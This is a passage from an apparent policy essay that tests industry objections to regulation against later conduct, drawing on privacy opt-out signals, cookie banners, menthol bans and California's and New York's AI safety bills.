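The DAA's opt-out program had been running since 2010, and participating companies stopped using a person's browsing data for targeted advertising when she opted out. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out its gaps. It bound only companies that had joined, and it stopped targeted advertising but not tracking. It also stored each person's choice in a cookie, so anyone who cleared her cookies to protect her privacy also erased her opt-out. The DAA had a browser plug-in that prevented this, but users had to install it separately.

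On the five questions, the tool did well on timing and partly reached the goal. Users carried most of the burden, and the DAA wanted Congress to accept the tool instead of a binding rule.

### The same signal with a legal duty

Before California required websites to honour privacy signals, a state law required them only to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. Most said they didn't recognise it. The National Law Review reports that the state's attorney general had this in mind in 2020 when he rejected voluntary compliance with the next signal.

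That signal is Global Privacy Control. A browser with the setting turned on sends the line "Sec-GPC: 1", which is technically almost the same as its predecessor, but the law had changed. California's 2018 privacy act had given residents the right to tell a business to stop selling their personal data, and Global Privacy Control lets them exercise that right on every site they visit. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, California has required businesses to obey the signal since January 2021. The state fined the cosmetics chain Sephora $1.2 million in 2022.

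Comparing the two signals helps separate the old objections about the signal from those about the duty to obey it.

| Objection to Do Not Track | What it concerned | California's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browsers turned it on for users | The signal | A 2025 law requires a setting that users can configure |
| Users didn't know what it did | The signal | The same law makes browser companies explain its effect |
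| Nobody agreed what "tracking" meant | The obligation | The privacy act defines selling and sharing data |
| Too many people would send it | The obligation | Companies must obey however many people send it |

Better design can resolve a company's objection to the signal, but not its objection to the obligation, because the company doesn't want to have to stop.

Companies can evidently act on the signal when the law requires it. According to PPC Land's description of Google's documentation, when Google's advertising systems detect the signal in states with such laws, they serve only non-personalised advertisements. Google has added states as their laws took effect. But audits have found that many companies don't comply.

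Global Privacy Control is also narrower than Do Not Track was. It restricts selling data, sharing it and using it to target advertisements elsewhere, but a company may still use the data it collects on its own sites. Some academics think this favours large platforms over the smaller advertising firms that compete with them. A small firm could reasonably object to that, and a browser setting wouldn't solve its problem.

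The remaining gap was in the browsers. Consumer Reports' *Key privacy legislation that would require universal opt-out signals in browsers* criticized Chrome, Safari and Edge for offering no built-in way to send the signal, which left most Californians with a right that was hard to use. The California Legislature's *California Opt Me Out Act*, which the governor signed in October 2025, forbids companies to develop or maintain a browser without a setting to send the signal from 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy for a reasonable person to find and configure.

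Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2024. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the technology trade association TechNet and other business groups as opponents of the 2025 version, which then also covered mobile operating systems. By the time the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it, the bill covered only browsers and the engines inside them, and the committee recorded "no timely opposition". Removing mobile operating systems may have satisfied the opponents, or they may have missed the deadline.

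### A single national law

The other alternative is federal legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and similar groups have repeatedly asked Congress for a national privacy standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Congress has since considered three main proposals.

| Bill | Effect on state privacy laws | Could individuals sue? | What happened |
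| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, 2022 | Overrides many, with exceptions | Yes, within limits | A House committee approved it 53–2, but the full House never voted |
| American Privacy Rights Act, 2024 | Overrides most | Yes | A House committee cancelled its vote |
| SECURE Data Act, 2026 | Overrides any that relate to its provisions | No | A subcommittee held a hearing in June |

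The Chamber objected to the 2022 bill because it let individuals sue and left some state laws standing. LaCasse reports in *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress* that the Business Software Alliance and the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce supported a bill at the 2026 hearing that does neither. So when at least part of the business lobby called for a federal law, it meant one on particular terms.

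Some lawmakers and regulators, like businesses, had conditions for supporting a federal privacy law. In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), a privacy lawyer blames some of the earlier failures to pass one on lawmakers from California and other states who would not let Congress override their states' laws. Since 2022, California's privacy agency has opposed any federal bill that would do so. House Republican leaders opposed the 2024 bill, The Record reports.

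The disagreement over lawsuits is hard to settle by compromise because each side describes a real failure. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the hearing that the FTC and state attorneys general don't take individual cases, so a person whose deletion request a company ignores has no way to enforce it. Businesses can point to Illinois, where people may sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints without proper consent. Illinois limited such damages in 2024, which suggests that legislators can keep a right to sue without accepting ruinous awards.

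### What the 2026 bill would replace

The SECURE Data Act would give people the right to delete and correct their data and to opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. The bill would be a gain for the 28 states that had no comprehensive privacy law when the subcommittee met.

The bill would also limit data collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes a company discloses. The limit therefore depends heavily on what the company discloses. If a weather app discloses that it collects locations to sell advertising, that collection is within the limit. EPIC considers the bill weaker than the weakest state law.

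Some residents of states with stronger laws would lose protections. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said Californians could no longer delete their data from all data brokers in one step, and that Maryland could no longer ban the sale of sensitive data (Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026)). The bill doesn't require companies to obey a universal opt-out signal. Since it would override related state laws, it would probably also end California's requirement that companies obey Global Privacy Control, and people would again have to opt out one company at a time.

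Pallone also charged that the bill's sponsors had assembled it from state laws that "Big Tech" had pushed. Some evidence supports this. The bill largely follows Kentucky's law, which resembles Virginia's 2021 law. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. PPC Land notes that most laws modelled on Virginia's don't require companies to obey an opt-out signal.

Drafting a bill is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The text shows what the company would accept, and the company may know better than legislators how its systems work. But legislators should compare the text with the strongest law in force and ask the company why it left out each missing duty.

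### What the patchwork costs

Businesses say that differing state privacy laws are expensive to follow, particularly for small firms without lawyers. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance told the subcommittee that 22 states had such laws and had amended them about 30 times. A firm that sells nationwide has to track every change, even though some of that work doesn't protect anyone.

The best-known estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies. In 2022 it calculated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, companies would spend $98–112 billion a year complying with the laws of states other than their own.

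That figure is a poor guide to what a national law would save. It is a forecast for 50 state laws, and fewer than half the states had one in mid-2026. It also includes the full cost of complying with other states' laws, but the complaint is about the extra cost of the differences between them. Companies would still have to answer deletion requests under a federal law. Goodloe herself said that 21 of the 22 laws share the same core structure, which should make complying with several cheaper, though she warned that amendments were making them less alike.

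The Kentucky Chamber's president cited a 2025 U.S. Chamber survey in which about two-thirds of small businesses worried that differing state laws would raise their compliance and legal costs. Those costs are real, but the survey gives no amount, and nobody seems to have measured them well. Many state laws exempt firms that hold data on few residents, although Quinlan reports that states are lowering those thresholds.

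A company that asks a state to wait for Congress is, for now, asking it to have no rule. In September 2026, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, called the chance of a federal law that year "vanishingly small". Delay also makes the problem worse as more state laws take effect: Oklahoma's, Louisiana's and Alabama's in 2027, and a broader one in Vermont in 2028.

### When an alternative shows good faith

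If an objector keeps supporting their alternative once it starts to cost them money, that is good evidence that they share the goal. The advertisers' 2012 promise looked strong, and nobody could have known from its wording that they would abandon it when a quarter of users sent the signal. A regulator can ask objectors in advance whether they would still honour the signal if half their users sent it.

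A legislature can also write the alternative into the law. In 2012 Congress could have given advertisers their nine months and made the signal binding if they missed the deadline, while keeping their condition that the user must have chosen to send it. A company that expected to keep its promise would have lost little by agreeing. If it wanted the bill dropped first, it was using the promise as a substitute for the bill, even if it sincerely hoped to deliver.

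Legislators can ask a company that wants a national privacy law whether it would accept one as strict as California's that replaced every state law. This would eliminate the differences between state laws, so a company that accepts has shown that its complaint was about those differences. A company that refuses may have good reasons, such as the cost of lawsuits, but it is objecting to the content of the rules, and legislators should judge its objection on that basis. They can also ask privacy advocates how strong a federal law would have to be for them to let it override state laws.

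## Watch how companies comply

Once a rule takes effect, an objector has to act, and outsiders can compare what it does with what it said.

Suppose the town builds its speed humps even though a delivery firm warned that its vans would no longer finish their rounds. If the vans finish on time in the first week, the warning was wrong. If the drivers avoid the humps by speeding down the lane behind the school, the firm has obeyed the rule, but parents have reason to doubt that it shared the goal. If the firm replans its routes, starts earlier and still can't finish, its warning deserves more credit than the town gave it.

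When companies comply quickly and cheaply, as they did with the vinyl chloride rule, that is evidence against an earlier claim that compliance was impossible. It doesn't show that the company lied, because engineers sometimes find solutions they didn't expect.

When a company complies with a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose, its compliance is little evidence of whether the rule is feasible. It is a reason to doubt that the company supports the goal, but only if the company claimed to support it and had an affordable way to act on that claim. A failure to comply supports the company's objection if the company can show that it tried, for example with budgets, dated tests or supplier contracts.

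### Other explanations for the same conduct

A company may ignore a rule because nobody enforces it, and its conduct is then better evidence about enforcement than about the technology. It may also have misread an unclear rule. If so, its conduct should change soon after a regulator clarifies the rule.

Averages can hide differences between large and small companies. A trade association may represent both a chain with 40 web developers and a shop whose owner built the website herself. Even if the chain complies in a week, the association's warning could still be true for the shop.

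A rule may also change before it takes effect, as the respirator requirements for vinyl chloride did. Easy compliance with the final version therefore doesn't prove that a warning about the draft was wrong.

### Cookie banners in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Together with an older directive, it requires websites to get visitors' consent before storing tracking cookies, and to make refusing as easy as accepting. Most sites ask through a banner, and many added one by the May deadline. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) reports that consent notices appeared on 46.1 percent of sites in January 2018 and 62.1 percent at the end of May.

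Far fewer sites let visitors refuse cookies. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024. The true shares may be lower, because the software missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject option.

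The sites without a reject button probably had the technical means to include one. Many sites buy their banners from specialist suppliers. In 2024, 55 percent of the sites using Cookiebot, the most common supplier, offered a reject option, so the rest probably could have too. In May 2021 the advocacy group noyb challenged 500 sites that used another supplier, OneTrust. By August, 42 percent of them had fixed the problems.

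Websites had a reason to leave out the opt-out button. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing it from a banner's first page raises the consent rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. Sites that offer a reject option can still steer visitors toward accepting. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86 percent of those with a reject option used visual design to encourage acceptance.

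Small firms may deserve some benefit of the doubt. *SoK* found that 38 percent of banner suppliers offered no design without such nudges, so a shop owner who installed a standard banner may never have chosen to steer anyone.

Weak enforcement explains part of the delay. In December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for not offering a reject button alongside the accept button, and Google then changed its banners across the EU. Reject options became much more common on French sites over the following months. Dimova and colleagues found no similar jump after CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021. French site owners apparently waited for a penalty before complying. One of the researchers works for CNIL and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it.

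The comparison between countries is less clear. Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a reject option correlated more strongly with whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62) than with its number of cases (0.42). Denmark had the highest share in 2024, at 61 percent, with no recorded fines. A country that cares about privacy may have both active regulators and careful websites, so these correlations can't show which measure worked. Regulators also disagreed about whether the two buttons had to appear together. The Italian authority discouraged showing them together, so a missing reject button on an Italian site's first page is weaker evidence of bad faith.

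Counting buttons also doesn't measure tracking, which the law is meant to limit. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study that loaded the same 525 popular sites from ten countries. Sites loaded from EU countries made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers. That is a substantial benefit, even though many banners still break the rules.

The banner studies show that a cheap way to serve the law's purpose was available and that most sites didn't use it. They can't show that anyone's forecast was wrong, because it is hard to find a statement from before the GDPR in which a particular publisher or trade association said that a reject button would be impossible or too costly.

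### Opt-out signals in California

In California, the advertisers' earlier statements are easier to find. When the attorney general was drafting rules under the state's privacy act, the IAB, the online advertising association that Rothenberg had led, supported more consumer choice but called some of the new duties "excessively burdensome to implement" (IAB, 2019). MediaPost's *Ad Industry Asks California To Scrap 'Extralegal' Do-Not-Track Mandate* reports another objection, that a browser signal doesn't let people choose between companies.

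The Association of National Advertisers wanted companies to be free to offer a different opt-out instead, according to MediaPost's *ANA Seeks To Postpone California Privacy Enforcement*. The association also asked for clearer rules and for enforcement to begin in January 2021 instead of July 2020 (ANA, 2020). IAB's *Industry Letter to CA OAG Regarding User Enabled Global Privacy Controls* (2021) repeated a complaint about Do Not Track, that companies couldn't tell whether a user had chosen to send the signal.

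Companies have had to obey the Global Privacy Control signal since January 2021, so compliance data are a way to test the request for more time. They don't show whether the attorney general had the authority to impose the duty.

*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of visiting 11,708 sites three times with the signal on. Many sites record each visitor's choice in a short code that advertising companies can read. Among sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one such code, 44 percent set every code to "opted out" in December 2023, 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April. An earlier study found 12 percent in August 2022, though with a different sample.

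*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) tested 7,896 sites in late 2025 and found that about 47 percent of those using either of two industry codes set it correctly. So almost five years after the duty began, about half of these sites still didn't pass on the signal. The advertisers had asked for a six-month delay, so lack of time can't be the main explanation. The sites that did pass it on show that this step was feasible.

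A correct code protects nobody if advertisers don't receive it. Aziz and Wilson found that sites never sent either code to 82.7 percent of the advertisers in their data. When the researchers opted out, only 5 to 7 percent of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, tiny images that report a visit, though most loaded fewer. IAB had asked for more consumer choice, but it made only a limited contribution, designing both codes and leaving each site or its supplier to build the software.

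These results don't prove that every such site broke the law. A site may keep sending data to a contractor whose contract bars it from using the data for its own purposes, and outsiders can't see those contracts. Advertisers may also receive opt-outs in a format the researchers didn't recognise.

Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal (2026), in *PrivAudit*, compared what sites promised with what they did. Among sites subject to California's law whose privacy policies claimed to honour the signal, 39 percent set no fewer targeting cookies when they received it. Setting a cookie isn't itself illegal, so the researchers treat this as a reason to investigate, but these companies can't say they hadn't heard of the signal.

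The firm webXray audited more than 7,000 sites and reported that Google kept tracking users in 86 percent of cases despite the opt-out signal, Meta in 69 percent and Microsoft in 50 percent, according to CalMatters (2026). Google said the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. Their objection is partly fair, because a cookie can remain after a company has stopped using it to target advertisements. webXray also sells its tool to lawyers who sue over privacy, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*. Consumer Reports checked for the advertisements themselves, and 12 of 40 retailers appeared to target its testers on other websites despite the signal (*Mixed Signals*).

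### What the enforcement cases add

Investigators can see more than outside auditors can. In November 2026, California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, fined FedEx $2.975 million. The company failed to honour opt-out signals and its cookie controls didn't work properly, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). A week later, the car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million. According to De La Torre's *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (2026), the vehicle maker Polaris settled for $910,986 after the agency saw the company's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking pixel.

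A broken button may be an accident, but it suggests that nobody tested it, and a company that cared about the result would have. The FedEx and Hertz orders now require these tests every quarter.

In one case, PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school sports events, had sent users to the advertising industry's own opt-out tools, the alternative that the industry had offered Congress in 2013. JD Supra's *CalPrivacy Fines PlayOn Sports $1.1M for CCPA Opt-Out and Notice Violations* reports that the agency ruled this didn't satisfy the law and fined the company $1.1 million. PlayOn had begun fixing its practices before it learned of the investigation, which counts in its favour.

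The agency's case against PlayOn, in February 2026, was only its fourth under the privacy act. The attorney general brought others, but a company that ignored the signal before then ran little risk. Company size matters too. The clothing company Filson persuaded the agency that it couldn't pay a multi-million-dollar fine. It paid $217,987 and had to stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026).

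Some of the remaining failures may come from unclear rules. The Network Advertising Initiative, another trade association, argued that clear rules promote compliance better than enforcement cases do (NAI, 2026). On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would explicitly name Global Privacy Control and clarify how signals apply to users whom a company knows only by a pseudonym. A company could honestly have been unsure about pseudonyms, but it had less reason to doubt that the signal itself counted, since California had fined Sephora over it in 2022.

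The same association now offers a browser extension that sends the signal, but still opposes default settings (NAI, 2025). This fits its claim that it objects to the defaults, not to people opting out. However, the extension has little effect on its members as long as few people install it. A better test begins in January 2027, when browsers in California must offer the setting and many more people may use it.

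### Substitutes for menthol cigarettes

The EU banned cigarettes with a "characterising flavour" in 2016 but exempted menthol until May 2020, and the same rule applied in Britain. Canadian provinces began banning menthol in 2015, and a nationwide ban on menthol as an ingredient followed in 2017. In Europe, a cigarette could still contain menthol if smokers couldn't clearly smell or taste it.

Companies used the gaps this left in the rules. Matthes, Evans-Reeves and colleagues (2026) reviewed 308 sources on what the tobacco industry did after governments adopted new rules, in *The policy implementation playbook*. In Britain, companies sold menthol cigarillos and cards that add flavour to a pack of cigarettes. In Denmark, they put menthol aroma in pack lids, a practice the authorities later ruled illegal. Japan Tobacco International said it still used menthol there, but within the law. In Canada,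 stickers on the wrappers directed smokers to non-menthol alternatives.

Of the 24 sources on flavour bans, 18 described ways around the rules. The review included only conduct that could weaken a policy, so it would leave out a company that simply stopped selling menthol cigarettes. The count therefore doesn't mean that companies evaded three-quarters of such bans.

The substitutes also provide different evidence about a company's goals. Philip Morris International marketed its heated tobacco in Britain as "the closest alternative to menthol cigarettes", which fits its stated aim of moving smokers to products that don't burn tobacco. Selling menthol cigarillos would be harder to reconcile with that aim, because they burn tobacco just as cigarettes do.

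The British study *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* compares figures from surveys of menthol smokers' habits in Canada and the Netherlands before and after the bans.

| After the ban | Canada | Netherlands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Still smoked menthol | 20% | 33% |
| Switched to non-menthol cigarettes | 59% | 40% |
| Quit smoking | 22% | 26% |

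The British researchers suggest that banning the ingredient may work better, because fewer Canadians kept smoking menthol. But the Dutch quit slightly more often, so the table doesn't show that Canada's version did more for health. Some people were mistaken about what they smoked. When researchers checked the brands, only 11 percent of the Canadians were still smoking menthol. In the Netherlands, 70 percent of those who said they smoked menthol used a non-menthol replacement brand, according to *Illicit purchasing and use of flavour accessories*.

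Some of these smokers would have quit anyway, so judging the bans requires a comparison group. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* reports that 24 percent of daily menthol smokers in Ontario had quit a year after the ban, compared with 14 percent of daily non-menthol smokers. After adjustment, menthol smokers were 1.62 times as likely to quit (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 2.42). *Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction* reports a smaller gap in a separate Canadian study, 21.5 percent against 14.0 percent after two years.

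Menthol sales in Ontario immediately fell almost to zero, so companies could comply. Total cigarette sales fell by 11 percent, but menthol had only about 5 percent of the Canadian market, so something else must have contributed.

Testable predictions that cigarette makers gave EU or Canadian legislators before these bans are hard to find. The closest are companies' comments on the US proposal in 2022, when the EU and Canadian bans were already in force. British American Tobacco denied that menthol affects quitting. The Canadian results are evidence against that claim, although losing a favourite brand might prompt some people to quit whatever its flavour.

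Altria warned that a menthol ban would push sales into criminal markets. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* describes a study that found no increase in illicit purchasing after Canada's bans. That finding is weaker evidence about the United States, where menthol has more than a third of the market and a ban would leave far more customers looking for a supplier.

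### Write the test down first

Researchers had to piece these comparisons together afterwards, often from statements too vague to test. A regulator can avoid this by writing down the test before a rule takes effect.

CalPrivacy's December proposal would also require companies to honour the opt-out signal before they load trackers used to sell or share data. The agency is taking comments until 20 January 2027. If a retailers' association replies that checking the signal first would make its members' pages much slower, the agency could ask how much slower and record the answer.

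| Item | What the agency writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Checking the signal first will add more than one second to the time a typical member's page takes to load |
| Date | Six months after the rule takes effect |
| Measure | Loading times before and after the change on 100 large and 100 small members' sites, chosen at random |
| Result that would refute it | At least 80 sites in each group check the signal first, with a median delay below 0.2 seconds |
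| Result that would support it | Sites whose owners can document a serious attempt still have a median delay above one second |
| When the test doesn't count | The agency changes this requirement before it takes effect |

Measuring large retailers and small shops separately keeps the large retailers' success from hiding the small shops' problems. If few sites comply and the owners of the others can't show that they tried, the result is inconclusive, and the agency should look first at its own enforcement.

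The agency should send the table to the association before the rule takes effect. The association may know that a median would hide a serious delay on older phones, and the agency can then add a measure for those phones. If the association rejects every measure and proposes none of its own, the warning gives the agency little reason to delay the rule.

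## Follow companies' positions from one AI safety bill to the next

Regulators can judge compliance only after a rule takes effect, but they can learn something sooner when a bill fails and its author writes another. The new bill may meet the objections to the old one, and regulators can then see whether each objector supports it, stays opposed or finds a new objection.

Suppose the town drops its speed humps and proposes the camera that the resident with two children had asked for. If she supports it, she probably meant what she said. A neighbour who had also worried about the ambulances now objects that the camera would record his number plate. He couldn't have raised this objection to the humps, so he may be sincere. If he complains instead that nobody has counted the cars on the street, the town should ask why he didn't say so earlier, since the same complaint applied to the humps.

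A company may still oppose the new bill because it had several objections and the bill addressed only one. If the company changes its position, it may have learned something, or it may like the new bill because the bill requires nothing beyond what the company already does. For each change of position, it helps to ask what changed in the bill, what reason the company gave and what it would lose by taking the new position.

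### The veto and the bill that followed

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message supported the bill's goal but opposed its mechanism. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument, central to OpenAI's letter, that the state should leave the subject to Congress. His main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and he wanted rules based on better evidence about where the technology was going.

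Newsom then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, calls the approach "very light-touch". The bill requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bill also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and it legally protects employees who report dangers.

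SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's yearly audits, shutdown requirement, or ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The new bill met most of the specific objections from 2024.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Who made it | SB 53 as passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreed safety standards exist | SIIA and CTA, Andreessen Horowitz | Sets no standard, and lets each company explain its own methods |
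| Developers would be liable for models that others build on theirs | The coalition in CCIA's letter | Penalises only the developer's own failures, such as ignoring its framework |
| 72 hours is too short for reporting incidents | Anthropic | Allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection shouldn't cover contractors | Anthropic | Leaves contractors out |
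| Dangerous smaller models would escape | California Chamber of Commerce's coalition, Newsom | Still covers only the largest models |
| Congress should make the rules | OpenAI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Remains a state law, but federal rules can replace part of it |

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, although the new bill used the same computing threshold and so did not address his main complaint. Late amendments had narrowed SB 53 by raising the yearly revenue above which developers face the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million.

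Newsom had a reasonable case for changing his position. He had received the expert report he wanted, the bill requires a yearly review of which companies it should cover, and a gap in coverage matters less when a law mostly requires disclosure. Still, if a trade association had changed its position like this, we might suspect that its first objection was a pretext. Newsom's change suggests that the burden of SB 1047 mattered more to him than his message implied.

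### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025

KQED reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047's "precise tests" would have been too rigid and soon out of date. He described the company's fears in July 2024 fairly, but his description was less accurate for the final bill, which let each developer write its own protocol.

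The endorsement fits what Anthropic had asked for, but it is fairly weak evidence that the company would accept a costly rule. SB 53 included the 15-day deadline and the exclusion of contractors that Anthropic had failed to get in 2024, and it dropped the customer checks for computing clusters that the company had wanted deleted. Amodei also said that Anthropic already did the testing and disclosure that the bill required. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he later wrote that the company had withheld its support until the bill exempted all but the biggest developers. That exemption helped Anthropic's smaller competitors, so self-interest doesn't easily explain why Anthropic wanted it, unless the company was responding to accusations that it wanted rules to crush them.

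In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This position was narrower than the one it took in 2024. OpenAI now accepted that California might have a law and wanted to avoid doing the same work twice.

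The federal agreement was the weak point. The EU code is public and has a detailed chapter on safety, but a voluntary agreement with an agency might contain few duties, and outsiders might never see it. California accepted only part of the idea. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office can let developers follow a designated federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI praised it for creating a path towards harmony with federal rules. OpenAI therefore became more supportive once a bill partly met its objection, though the bill had also become cheap to comply with.

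In a post on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but that Wiener had to compromise because the bill needed at least one other large AI company to be neutral. He gave the same explanation for SB 1047, saying that Anthropic had spent weeks trying to soften the industry's opposition and had nearly succeeded, until the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. This is one company's account of private talks, and it makes that company look good, but the committee also records that Wiener narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

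### The European code of practice

The EU code shows which companies will accept similar duties elsewhere. It is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way to show compliance with the duties the EU's AI Act has imposed on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

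OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

OpenAI's signature supports its complaint about duplication, because OpenAI had accepted a set of safety duties before asking California to recognise them. The commitment carried little risk at first, because the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking these parts of the Act until August 2026. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't show that it opposes safety rules, since it still has to obey the Act and may prefer to prove its compliance in its own way. But when Meta asks for a single international standard, people can now ask what it would change in the code. xAI's choice is the easiest to interpret. It accepted duties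 on catastrophic risk and objected to the rest, so it can't be objecting to safety rules as such.

### The trade groups that didn't move

The committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended".

In 2024, the California Chamber's coalition told Newsom that it would support "something similar" through an executive order or a bill the next year. The next year's bill, SB 53, was much milder than SB 1047 and based on the report of the governor's own experts. The Chamber didn't clearly honour the condition it had set.

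One innocent explanation is timing. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. Another is that the coalition had complained in 2024 that dangerous smaller models would escape the law, which was still true of SB 53. However, a group worried about this should have wanted the bill to cover more models. The same amendments removed smaller models from the bill, and the committee says the changes responded to opponents. A legislator could have asked the Chamber for bill text that covered smaller models and that its members would support.

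SB 53 also resolved CCIA's main complaint, about liability for modified models, but CCIA only softened its position to a conditional "no". An association whose members disagree may find it hard to go further, as the SB 1047 coalition's letter suggested, so the individual companies' positions are more informative.

### New York and Leading the Future

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced most of it with text modelled on SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum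 penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

These amendments test the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The second large state to act copied most of the first one's law, so there was little of the conflict that opponents had predicted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, finds that they share four elements: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version and also asked for a federal law.

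But New York achieved consistency by weakening its own bill. A company that asks states to pass matching laws may want to avoid duplicate paperwork, or it may expect the stricter state to weaken its rules. Legislators can distinguish these motives by asking whether the company would support matching laws at the stricter state's level.

Some people in the industry opposed New York's RAISE Act through elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and said it wanted national AI rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress.

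The super PAC was trying to keep Bores, who wanted strong safety rules, out of Congress, which would have to pass any national rule. A donor can sincerely think that a national rule would be better and that Bores would vote for bad ones, but the campaign against him is evidence that the super PAC's backers cared about the content of the rules as well as who made them. Such concern is unsurprising from Andreessen Horowitz, which objected to SB 1047 in detail. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy.

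Anthropic also spent money on politics, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes paying to counter Leading the Future as part of the company's defensive work that year. By his account, the donation lost Anthropic some goodwill in Washington. It also served the company's reputation and its preferred rules, just as Brockman's donation served his.

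### What is known about compliance with SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the main developers published the frameworks it requires. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists and compare it with the report on each new model, but little else. Developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state must publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by 1 January 2027.

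The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Both could be partly right, but the dispute shows a weakness in the law. It mostly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves, and vague promises are easier to keep. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

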